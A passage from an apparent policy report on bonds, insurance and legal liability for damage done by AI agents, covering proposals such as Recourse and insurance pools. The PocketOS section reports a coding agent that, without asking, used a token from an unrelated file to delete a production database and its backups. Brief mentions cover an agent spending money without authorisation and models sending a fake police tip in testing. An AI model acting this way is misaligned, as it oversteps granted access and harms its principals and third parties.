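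The federal government did worse than Texas. *Reform Federal Oil and Gas Bonding*, by Taxpayers for Common Sense, describes how for sixty years a company could cover all its wells on a federal lease with a $10,000 bond, or all its federal wells in the country with a $150,000 bond. Public Citizen cites an official estimate that this came to $2,122 a well. Cleaning up a well costs $35,000 to $200,000, so the bonds covered 1 to 6 per cent of the cost.

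Reform has raised the minimum federal bond to $150,000 for a lease or $500,000 for all of a company's wells in one state. At an average cleanup cost of $71,000 per well (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2026), that would cover two wells or seven. Some wells cost much more. ProPublica's *Oil companies must set aside more money to plug wells* reports that the Interior Department set aside $250,000 each for about 600 polluting or dangerous wells. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found a similar shortfall in state bonds, which in 11 of 13 states would not pay for plugging an average abandoned well.

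Many small claims can use up a freight broker's $75,000 bond. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Broker and Freight Forwarder Financial Responsibility* (2023) estimates that about 1.3 per cent of brokers have a claim paid from their bond or trust fund in a given year. The average claim is only $1,900, so it takes about 40 to exhaust the bond, but as many as 18 per cent of the brokers with paid claims may face claims that total more than $75,000. A court then usually divides the money in proportion to the claims. If truckers are owed $750,000, each gets 10 per cent of what they are owed, and the broker loses no more of the bond by cheating another trucker.

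Texas has also tried to reduce the number of neglected wells that each bond covers. In 2025 its legislature passed a bill that would make companies plug wells inactive for at least 15 years (Texas Tribune, 2025). Limiting how much an AI agent can do before its earlier actions are judged would likewise reduce the liabilities that each bond has to cover.

### What bonds cost honest companies

Larger bonds would have fixed many of these failures, but honest companies have to post them too. A company that posts $100,000 in Treasury bonds as security still collects the interest, but if the Treasuries pay 4 per cent and it could have earned 12 per cent by investing in its business, it loses $8,000 a year. It can instead pay a surety a fee to guarantee the bond, which leaves most of its money free. The fee should be lower for careful companies if the surety can tell which ones they are.

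The cost falls hardest on small firms. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could do millions of dollars of damage but is unlikely to, so its expected harm is only $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would shut out people who could pay for the expected harm and would run the plant reasonably well. Compulsory liability insurance lets some of them in, because they pay a premium instead of finding the whole sum. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that insurance weakens customers' incentive to be careful when the insurer cannot observe how careful they are. A surety bond has less of this effect, because the surety can try to recover from the customer what it pays out.

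Small freight brokers told the regulator that a $75,000 bond was too much, while truckers said it was too little, Heavy Duty Trucking reports. Both can be right, because a flat sum is too high for a broker with a few customers and too low for one with thousands. A bond based on how much a company could gain from wrongdoing would be easier on newcomers. If each wrongful action brings in $2, a new deployer limited to 500 actions before a settlement needs a bond of about $1,000. The deployer could raise that limit as it earned more.

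The Texas figures do not show whether bonds drive out too many small firms. Nearly three in ten of the smallest drillers left in a year, and some of them may have been careful people who could not find a surety. But little useful production seems to have been lost, because others took over many of the good wells. Among the smallest 60 per cent of drillers, about 13 per cent of the most productive leases changed hands that year, compared with about 4 per cent in the years around it. The loss would be more serious if only the largest AI companies could get a bond, because new competitors might have built safer agents.

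Sureties may also refuse to cover AI companies at all. They can inspect an oil company's wells and look up its record, but they may have no history of losses from which to price a bond for a new kind of agent. A refusal would then be weak evidence that a particular applicant is dangerous. Texas lets drillers deposit cash or a letter of credit instead of a bond. A similar rule would let some AI companies operate without a surety, though they would need the cash and no surety would inspect them. Waiving the bond for companies that cannot get one would exempt many of those least able to pay for harm.

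Penalties high enough to make up for weak detection also make an adjudicator's mistakes expensive. Suppose an honest deployer's agent takes a million lawful actions, and the adjudicator wrongly condemns one in 10,000 of them. If the penalty is $200, the deployer pays $20,000 for those 100 mistakes. If victims could prove 10 per cent of real violations instead of 1 per cent, the penalty could fall to $20 and the same mistakes would cost $2,000. The bond for 50,000 independent violations would still have to be $100,000, because victims would prove ten times as many claims and each penalty would be a tenth as large. The bond could be smaller only if the adjudicator ruled sooner, before so many violations had built up.

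## Bonds and insurance for damage done by AI agents

A ruling can come much sooner if both sides agree beforehand what counts as damage, how to measure it and how much to pay. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes Recourse, a system designed around such agreements. It covers damage that an AI agent does during a task it had permission to carry out, such as changing a customer's database. The deployer locks up money as collateral in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The contract releases the money under fixed rules, so a victim can collect it without the deployer's cooperation.

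### Agreeing on the damage in advance

Recourse covers damage that the deployer can mostly repair, if the remaining loss is limited and measurable. An edit to a file needs no bond if the software keeps earlier versions, because the agent can undo it. Leaked data, irreversible payments and damaged reputations could cause losses of any size, so Recourse excludes them and would put such actions behind a strict approval step. Recourse would not have helped Matt Robb, whose address Muse gave to a stranger.

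Before the agent acts, the deployer registers a contract for one kind of action on one set of data. The contract specifies a repair method, the covered losses, a formula for the payout, the evidence required, the deadlines and the bond. The software blocks the action if the terms are too vague to calculate a payout, or if the bond is smaller than the largest possible payout.

In the designers' main example, an agent with permission to delete records from one part of a Postgres database deletes too many. The payout depends on how many rows are lost and how long the database is down, and is capped at $1,000. The deployer has posted a $10,000 bond.

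The software that connects the agent to the database signs a receipt recording the agent's instruction and the state of the data before and after. A repair program then restores a backup and signs a second receipt, which records what it could not restore and how long the repair took. If the contract pays 10 cents for each lost row and $5 for each minute offline, a customer still missing 2,000 rows after an hour's outage can claim $500. Prize courts also returned the property first and then considered damages for any remaining loss.

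The claimant puts down a deposit, and the claim stays open to challenge for a fixed period. If nobody challenges it, the smart contract pays. An arbitrator hears claims where the evidence is weak or the payout depends on someone's judgement.

How a claim is settled depends largely on who signed the receipts. A claim can take the fast route if the database provider signed them, or if anyone can check them against public records. If only the deployer's software signed them, the claim goes to arbitration, because the deployer could have altered them. If the deployer misses the deadline for the repair receipt, its bond is frozen, and the claim goes to arbitration or to a default payout set in the contract. Judge Peters made a similar rule against captors who sent in a ship without witnesses.

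The agent can keep working while claims are pending, as long as the bond covers them all plus the most its next action could cost. Ten pending claims of $1,000 each would use up the $10,000 bond and stop the agent until the deployer added money. This limits how much damage an agent's violations can do before the claims are decided, though unreported damage may not count towards the limit.

Recourse pays a customer who has agreed to the terms, whereas a privateer's bond was meant to protect strangers. A stranger whose data an agent deletes has no contract that sets a repair method or a price.

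### Who checks the claims

Paying unchallenged claims saves a great deal of work, but it relies on someone to catch the false ones. Recourse tries to make this profitable. A challenger puts down a deposit too, and whoever wins the dispute takes the loser's deposit. If the claimant deposits A, the challenger deposits γ × A, checking the claim costs c, and the challenger has a probability p of winning, then on average the challenger gains

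p × A − (1 − p) × γ × A − c

Setting this to zero gives the lowest chance of winning at which a challenge is worth making:

p* = (γ + c/A) / (1 + γ)

If the challenger and claimant each deposit $100 and checking a claim costs $10, the challenger needs at least a 55 per cent chance of winning to break even. With deposits of $20 each, the challenger needs at least a 75 per cent chance, so small claims attract fewer challengers. Lowering the challenger's deposit encourages more challenges, including bad ones. If the challenger deposited $50 against the claimant's $100, the challenger could break even on claims that were 60 per cent likely to be valid.

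The formula probably makes checking look more profitable than it is, because it includes the cost of only one check. Someone who looks for false claims has to check honest ones too. If one claim in twenty is false and each check costs $10, finding a false claim worth $100 takes $200 of checking. Nobody would do this for profit unless at least one claim in ten was false. So fewer people would look for false claims as they became rarer.

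A deployer has a better reason to check claims, since its own bond pays them. It will often know from its records that a customer is exaggerating. Outside challengers matter more when a surety has put up the money, or when the deployer is too careless to read the claims against it.

### How Recourse performed

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested Recourse on simulated database work with deliberate faults. The following results come from one version of the test, in which a unit of harm is one deleted row:

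| Safeguard | Harm done | Repaired | Paid for | Left uncompensated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 6,796 | 0 | 0 | 6,796 |
| Permission check only | 6,796 | 0 | 0 | 6,796 |
| Permission check and repair | 6,796 | 1,796 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Human approval | 3,967 | 0 | 0 | 3,967 |
| Ordinary escrow | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |
| Recourse | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |

Across ten versions, Recourse left 49.8 per cent less uncompensated harm than a permission check with repair, give or take 12.6 percentage points. Much of this improvement came from blocking actions rather than from the bond. In the version above, uncompensated harm fell by 2,530 units, of which 1,332 came from actions Recourse blocked and 1,198 from payouts. Human approval prevented even more harm, and the test did not combine it with repair.

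In the simulation, Recourse did exactly as well as ordinary escrow run by one trusted company under the same payout rules, so the blockchain itself did not reduce losses. Recourse uses a blockchain so that no single company can keep the money, block a challenge or erase the record of past claims. That could matter a lot between companies that distrust each other, but the simulation did not include an escrow company that cheated.

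The bond of ten times the maximum payout covered every claim when up to eight failures happened at once. With sixteen failures, it fell short by 2,983 units. A larger bond would have covered more simultaneous claims, but it would not have helped a customer whose single loss exceeded the $1,000 maximum.

Bad behaviour by the people checking claims did more damage. When nobody challenged inflated claims, losses were about five times as high as when everyone cooperated. When colluding challengers controlled half the disputes, the system wrongly rejected 58 per cent of claims. Both are worst cases, and a deployer would normally object to paying inflated claims.

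The designers also ran Recourse on real database, code-storage and cloud-settings software, but all on one computer that they controlled. Every receipt therefore came from the deployer's side, so under Recourse's rules the claims would have gone to arbitration. The designers have not yet connected the system to a cloud provider that signs receipts itself. Blockchain fees may also make small claims impractical. Settling an undisputed claim costs less than a cent at the price the designers measured on a test network, but $278 at the prices they assume for a busy network. The higher figure is more than a quarter of the $1,000 maximum payout in their example.

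### Protection that the user buys

In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose that the user pay for part of the protection. Some of them work for t54.ai and Virtuals, which build payment and trading systems for agents. Under their Agentic Risk Standard, an agent's fee stays in escrow until someone has checked the work. This is enough for a job like preparing slides, where the user can lose little more than the fee.

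Escrow can't protect money that the agent needs to do the job. Hua and colleagues give the example of Andy, who wants an agent to change 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars for a fee of $2. An underwriter, a company that takes on the risk of a loss in return for a premium, offers to cover the $10 for 20 cents if the agent's deployer posts $1 as collateral. If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, the underwriter repays Andy up to an agreed limit, and the collateral goes towards the cost. If the deployer refuses to post the dollar, Andy can cancel or go ahead at his own risk.

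The deployer could lose $3, its fee plus its collateral, on a job that could cost Andy $10. The underwriter bears most of the remaining loss. Whether the deployer takes enough care therefore depends on whether the underwriter demands more collateral from careless companies. As with Recourse, the policy protects only the customer, so a third party harmed by Andy's agent could not claim on it.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15 per cent. When the premium equalled the expected loss, users bought cover for 45 per cent of jobs and their average loss fell by 61 per cent, but the underwriter ended $1,412 in debt. Such a premium only breaks even on average, so a run of high losses can bankrupt the underwriter. Adding 10 per cent to the premium left the underwriter with a surplus. Doubling the premium cut the share of covered jobs to 13 per cent, and users'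 losses fell by only 24 per cent.

Users did best when the underwriter badly underestimated the risk. If it overlooked most of the risk, it sold cheap cover to most users and reduced their losses by up to 91 per cent. If it overlooked all of the risk, it ended up $67,483 in debt. The simulation kept paying claims after the money had run out, which a real underwriter could not do.

Demanding collateral also prevented between 12 and 23 per cent of failures, because some deployers refused to post it and their jobs did not go ahead. The simulation fixed each deployer's failure rate, so it could not test whether having money at stake makes a company more careful.

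### A bond that limits what the deployer owes

Companies have little reason to volunteer for a system that takes their money when their agents misbehave. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes limiting the liability of those that join. The people an agent affects decide whether it may run for a set period by contributing a special currency for or against it. The system takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots on each side and squares the total, so that broad support counts for more than a few large contributions. If five supporters give 4 units each and one opponent gives 36, the supporters score 100 and the opponent scores 36, so the agent runs even though the supporters gave only 20 units in total. The margin also determines how much computing power the agent may use, up to a safety limit that no vote can raise.

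If an investigation later confirms harm, the deployer forfeits its whole bond to the opponents who were harmed. Supporters and people who took no part get nothing, even if they were harmed too, which seems hard to justify if the aim is compensation. The deployer's liability is limited to the bond if its agent stayed within the approved limits, and has no cap if it didn't.

The cap would weaken deterrence for a company that could afford to pay more. If a $30,000 bond capped its liability, the company would act as if it had only $30,000. It would turn down the $2,000 safeguard against a $100,000 loss, even though that safeguard prevents $4,000 of harm on average. Once the company has forfeited the bond, it loses nothing more if its agent does further harm in the same period.

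But the cap gives deployers a strong reason to keep their agents within the approved limits, because under Resourced Authority a company loses its cap when its agent strays outside them. Justice Washington's ruling on the *Revenge*, by contrast, capped the owners' liability even though the crew had ignored their commission and robbed neutral ships. The deployer also forfeits the whole bond even if the confirmed harm was small, so the cap does not weaken deterrence for losses smaller than the bond.

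But the approved limits cover only facts that computer hardware can confirm, such as which model ran, how much computing it used and whether it kept to permitted tools. An agent can do a lot of damage with permitted tools, and the cap would still protect a deployer that had set it up carelessly. A court could withhold the cap from a deployer that had ignored a known fault. Otherwise the bond would have to be at least as large as the worst plausible harm, and larger still if victims could not always prove their losses.

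Chandra and colleagues avoid some of this problem by excluding irreversible harm and agents without a clear community to judge them. They think the design suits an agent that allocates a city's electricity, and they rule out personal assistants, which would include Muse and Dots. Even with the electricity agent, someone has to decide whether it caused harm. They would allow challenges and appeals to that decision, but admit that this half of the design depends on a trusted judge. They have proved some results about how people would contribute, but have not tried the system on a real agent.

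### What insurance adds to a bond

A bond large enough for a rare disaster ties up a lot of money. A deployer with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $5 million loss would need a $5 million bond to guarantee payment. Insurance might cost $50,000 a year plus the insurer's expenses and profit, because most customers will not have a loss that year. Insurance could therefore let small companies cover harms far larger than their savings.

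The drawback of insurance is that it deters less than a surety bond. The customer's reasons to be careful come mainly from the premium and the conditions the insurer sets for selling a policy.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers could make both depend on careful testing. Because past claims are a poor guide to agents whose abilities change every few months, they propose basing premiums on how often a particular agent fails at ordinary work, how much harm an attacker can make it do and how heavily the customer uses it. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 per cent based on engineers' safety reports. An insurer that repeated its tests could raise a deployer's premium before anyone was hurt, whereas a bond costs a careless deployer nothing extra until a victim proves a claim, unless a surety is monitoring the deployer.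 Trout and two of his co-authors work for a company that runs a certification standard for AI agents, so they have an interest in insurers relying on such tests.

Insurance also leaves more to argue about than a bond with a fixed payout. Suppose one fault makes an agent wrongly take $2 from each of 50,000 people, and the deployer's policy pays only the part of each loss above $1,000. The insurer pays nothing if every $2 is a separate loss, but $99,000 if the fault counts as one loss. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers and property owners had a similar dispute, worth billions of dollars, over whether the attacks on the two towers were one event or two. Trout and colleagues want AI insurance policies to specify how losses are counted.

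Faults shared by many agents threaten insurers as well as sureties, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80 per cent of business use. For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model. This would protect insurers from ruin, but it would remove cover just when many victims needed it. The exclusion would also be hard to apply, because without good logs it may be impossible to tell whether the model or the deployer's setup was at fault.

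### What insurers covered in late 2026

Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that did not mention AI. A deployer may well have a good claim under such a policy, but it cannot be sure. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that this silence could lead to disputes under several kinds of policy, including cyber and professional cover.

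American insurers have begun to exclude AI from general liability policies, which pay when a business injures people or damages property. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. A narrower one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and another applies to a company's products and completed work. The exclusions define generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses. This definition would probably include any agent built on a language model, whether it writes text or moves money.

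These exclusions became available in January 2026, and each insurer decides whether to use them. W.R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own versions, and state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of such forms, according to Trout and colleagues. An insurer can file an exclusion without changing its customers' policies, though a lawyer told Jergler she expected those changes to follow soon. By November, exclusions had spread through both general and professional liability insurance, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

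Insurers that cover cyberattacks have mostly gone the other way. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found them clarifying how existing policies apply to AI and adding few new exclusions. The insurer QBE, for example, still pays when AI causes an ordinary cyber incident. But agents can also cause losses without such an incident. A company might let an agent into its network to fix weaknesses, and the agent might exploit one of them and expose customers' data. A policy that requires a security breach may not pay, because there was no outside attacker and perhaps no unauthorised access at the start. Some executives were discussing exclusions for cases where a single model fails at many companies, and for expensive decisions by agents that worked as designed.

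A deployer can buy specialist insurance from firms such as Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL against problems such as poor performance and false output. Trout and colleagues found policies that paid up to $50 million, but described them as expensive, hard to get and often narrow. The largest companies would need ten to a hundred times that much cover.

Insurers have little experience to guide them. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke in October of "very limited claim activity to date" and warned that broad exclusions would cause confusion, according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). Marsh earns its money arranging insurance, so it would naturally prefer policies that cover more. But his colleague Nick Studer reasonably said that AI would often be impossible to separate from the other causes of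 a loss. If an employee approves a bad payment that an agent proposed, a customer and an insurer whose policy excludes AI could argue for years about whether the agent or the employee caused the loss.

When insurance excludes damage done by AI agents, a rich company has to pay for its agent's damage itself, which may make it more careful. A company with few assets can't pay, so its victims lose the money the insurer would have paid them.

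### Pools modelled on shipowners' clubs

Shipowners faced a similar gap in the 1850s, when a British law exposed them to large claims for injuries and damage that ordinary insurers did not want to cover, so they began to insure each other. Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, dates the first of these mutual clubs to 1855. Today twelve clubs insure more than 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share any claim above $10 million among themselves and together buy insurance for claims of up to $3.1 billion.

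Afroze proposes similar pools for AI in finance, healthcare and hiring. Developers and deployers would have to join once they passed a certain size, such as 10,000 employment decisions a year. Voluntary pools would tend to attract the riskiest companies, because careful ones would expect to pay for other companies' accidents. A victim would claim directly from the pool, without having to prove fault or identify the company responsible. The pool would then try to recover the money from any member that was negligent or broke its rules. It would pay claims of up to $50 million itself, share larger ones with the other pools, and buy insurance for anything above $500 million.

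This would help a victim who can't tell whether the developer or the deployer made the mistake, and it would still deter carelessness by pursuing the company at fault. Afroze also argues that members have an incentive to take care because they all pay for a large loss. That incentive is weak in a big pool. If 1,000 members share a $1 million loss equally, the careless one pays $1,000. The pool would have to charge careless members more, as Afroze suggests, or actually recover money from them.

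The pool's managers would also judge claims against the people who employ them. An elected board of developers and deployers would decide which harms to cover and would supervise the claims staff. Shipowners' clubs have the same structure, but an injured sailor or cargo owner can usually go to court. Victims of AI agents would need a similar right, or an adjudicator the members don't control.

Ships also mostly sink one at a time, but if all the hospitals in a pool used the same model, one defect could lead to claims against every member at once and bankrupt the pool. Sharing losses with the finance and hiring pools would not help much if their members used that model too.

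For disasters of this kind, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers and backed by other investors and the government. Some of the money could come from catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds put up the full sum in advance and lose it if a specified disaster happens. The bonds are safe for victims because the money is already there, but they are expensive and supply only about 0.5 per cent of cover in the cyber market.

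American nuclear power is already insured in layers. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government guarantees the rest. Trout and colleagues propose letting a government charge AI companies for a similar guarantee and attach security requirements to it. They contrast this with the federal terrorism insurance programme, which they call a straight subsidy. Some evidence suggests that programme has made the companies it protects less careful.

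## When a deployer is liable for its agent's actions

Liability insurance pays only when the insured company is liable, so its value to a victim depends on the law. In early December 2026, the United States had no federal statute that settled who pays for an AI agent's mistakes. Victims had to rely on older law on contracts, negligence, employees, defective products and hacking, much of which assumes that a person did the damage.

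### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In late April 2026, a coding agent working for the company deleted its live database. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The next day, the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some of his customers could not operate without the software.

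*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the agent ran into a credential problem while working in a staging environment, where programmers test changes before customers see them. The agent tried to fix the problem without asking anyone. In an unrelated file it found an access token, a kind of password for software, for PocketOS's account with the cloud provider Railway. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live database, and the recent backups were lost too.

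The AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups with one command, in nine seconds. The token it used gave blanket access, and Railway's system had no confirmation step, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy until Railway restored the data from its own off-site backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

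PocketOS was both the deployer and the first victim. Anthropic had developed the model, and another company had built Cursor around it. The rental companies lost access to their bookings, and some of their customers may have arrived to collect a car when nobody had a record of their booking. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that Crane blamed both the agent and Railway.

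### Contracts and their limits

The rental companies' simplest claim would be against PocketOS for breach of contract. They would have to prove that PocketOS promised them a working service and failed to provide it, and that the failure caused them a loss. They would not usually have to explain why the agent deleted the data, because a company that promises a service normally has to provide it even if its staff or software fails. PocketOS could still rely on any contract clause that excused outages or limited compensation.

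PocketOS could in turn claim against its suppliers, but software companies' business contracts commonly cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Suppose a supplier charges a deployer $100 a month for an agent, and the deployer has to pay its customers $50,000 for harm the agent caused. Under such a cap, the supplier owes at most $1,200, even if it was at fault, and the deployer bears the other $48,800. Apart from the damage to its reputation, a supplier worth billions then has as little reason to prevent the loss as a judgment-proof company with $1,200 in the bank.

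Suppliers can reasonably defend these caps. The deployer knows what its data is worth and decides which files the agent can open. If suppliers had to cover every customer's worst loss, they would charge all customers more, including those who use agents for trivial work. This defence is weaker for faults that the customer cannot find or fix. PocketOS, for example, could have kept the token out of the agent's reach but could not have retrained Claude. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability for the most powerful AI, complains that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto small firms that can hardly test the underlying model.

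A liability cap binds only the companies that agreed to it. A driver stranded at a rental desk never signed a contract with PocketOS, Railway or Anthropic, so none of them could use a cap to limit what they owed him. He would, however, need a basis other than contract for his claim.

### Proving carelessness

The usual ground for liability is negligence. The driver would have to prove that the defendant owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused him a foreseeable kind of harm.

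The driver could argue in a claim against PocketOS that a careful company would not leave a token with blanket access where an agent could find it, or rely on backups that one command could erase. Judges can assess these decisions without knowing how a language model works. A claim against Anthropic or Cursor's developer would be much harder. The driver would have to identify a failure in training, testing or safeguards and show that a better choice would have prevented this deletion, and the developers would hold most of the evidence.

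He would probably lose anyway. American courts generally do not award damages for negligence to a stranger whose loss is purely financial, and he lost only the extra cost of another car. Courts also disagree on whether deleted data counts as damaged property. A merchant whose ship a privateer seized did not have this problem, because he had lost physical property.

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Labour unions supported the bill, Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), while the state's Chamber of Commerce and the technology lobby TechNet opposed it, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow. A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone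 else. The California Legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on other defences.

AB 316 therefore does not make a careful company liable. In a California court, PocketOS could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody would have expected a coding agent to take a token from an unrelated file and use it on a live system. This argument comes close to the forbidden defence when an agent does something for the first time, and it gets weaker after each well-publicised accident. A company that leaves a similar token within an agent's reach in 2027 will find it hard to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

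The PocketOS case suggests that the difficulty of applying existing law to AI agents varies with the defendant. A claim against the deployer would depend mostly on familiar questions about passwords and backups, while the model's opacity would matter a great deal in a claim against its developer. Many scholars believe that existing law cannot cope with AI agents because the agents are opaque and unpredictable, a view that *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) traces to an assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive.

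Negligence also doesn't cover accidents that careful companies cause. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate test if reasonable care cannot remove the risk. Suppose a deployer takes every sensible precaution, and its agent still has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing $1,000 of damage to a stranger each time it acts. Over 10 million actions, the agent will do about $100,000 of damage, and the deployer will owe nothing under a negligence rule.

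### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

If a PocketOS employee had negligently deleted the database at work, the company would have been liable, however well it had trained and supervised him. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. Under the same rule, the owners of the privateer *Scourge* paid for plunder they had never ordered.

The rule that employers answer for their employees' faults is hard to apply to software. The law professor Adrian McCullagh argues that "AI agent" is a technical label and not an accurate legal one, in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026). In his view, an AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot consent, own property or bear responsibility. If he is right, it cannot be negligent either, and a victim must prove that the deployer itself was careless. On this view, a company could reduce its liability by replacing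 a careless clerk with software that makes the same mistakes.

Courts could avoid this by treating the agent's act as the company's own and asking whether a human who did the same thing would have been negligent. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject both legal personality for AI and the idea that it is merely a tool. They argue that liability must ultimately fall on people or companies.

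Courts and regulators have so far shown little sympathy for companies that disclaim responsibility for their software. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Schneier reports in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the court rejected the defence that users could check the facts themselves and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, also refuses to treat agents as independent actors.

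Agency law also determines who is bound when an agent makes a deal. Most American states let software form a contract on behalf of the person using it, even if nobody reviewed the terms. This is harder to apply when the agent exceeds its instructions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) cites a report that OpenAI's early agent Operator spent a user's money without authorisation.

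Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to spend no more than $100, and it orders a $300 chair. If the agent were a human assistant, the user would have to honour the order as long as he had given the shop good reason to believe the assistant had authority to place it. By the same reasoning, the shop has a strong claim to payment, because it received a valid order from an agent that the user had connected to his card. The user would then have to seek compensation from the agent's developer. But if the agent had shown the shop its $100 limit, the shop should bear the loss for ignoring it. A privateer's captain carried a written commission, and agents could likewise carry a statement of their limits that others can check.

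Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would regulate the relationship between agents and their users. He introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The draft Warner's office (2026) published in June gives agents a duty of loyalty to the user and restricts what they may do with the user's data. The duty of loyalty could help a customer whose agent favoured a shop that paid the agent's developer. It would not protect strangers, because an agent can be loyal to its user and still harm other people, much as a privateer's captain could serve the ship's owners well by seizing neutral vessels.

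### Defective products

Under product liability law, a victim can often recover by proving that a product was defective and that the defect caused his harm, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that in *Garcia v. Character.AI* a court allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot to proceed, but that ruling did not find the chatbot defective. PocketOS would face a further obstacle, because product liability usually covers injuries and damaged property but not lost business.

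The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, expressly includes software and AI systems. A manufacturer must pay for harm that its defective product causes, even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and the loss or corruption of data.

But only individuals can claim under the directive, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy do not count on their own. PocketOS and the rental companies could not have used the directive, and neither could Matt Robb, who complained that Muse gave a stranger his address. Someone whose agent destroyed their family photographs might well have a claim.

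The directive eases some of the problems of proof for the people it covers. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A manufacturer cannot exclude or limit this liability by contract, so a cap of twelve months' fees would not bind the owner of the photographs.

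The new directive does not apply to products on the market before 9 December, or to free, open-source software supplied outside a business. It affects developers far more than deployers. A deployer counts as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control, but not if it merely uses the agent carelessly.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered careless deployers. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Businesses as well as individuals could have used it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company harmed by another company's agent must therefore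 rely on national law, which varies by country.

### Hacking without a hacker

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets some victims sue for damages. They generally have to prove that the defendant intentionally entered a computer without permission or went beyond the permission it had, and usually that they lost at least $5,000. The act also rules out claims for negligent software design. PocketOS would have almost no chance under it, because the agent used PocketOS's own token and neither Anthropic nor Cursor's developer meant to enter Railway's systems or delete anything.

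Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him and describes a recent case in which Anthropic's models sent a fake tip to the police during testing. A person who knowingly did this could be prosecuted, but to prosecute Anthropic, the government would probably have to show that someone at the company knew or intended what the models would do.

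Weil's warning is most convincing for crimes that require intent. A victim of the same act might still win a negligence case by showing that the developer ignored a sensible precaution, but only if negligence law covers the kind of loss involved.

### Lawsuits or new rules

The Trump administration relies on liability as its main check on AI companies. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". On 9 October the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents at once and remedy any harm, but did not specify what would happen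 to companies that failed to do so.

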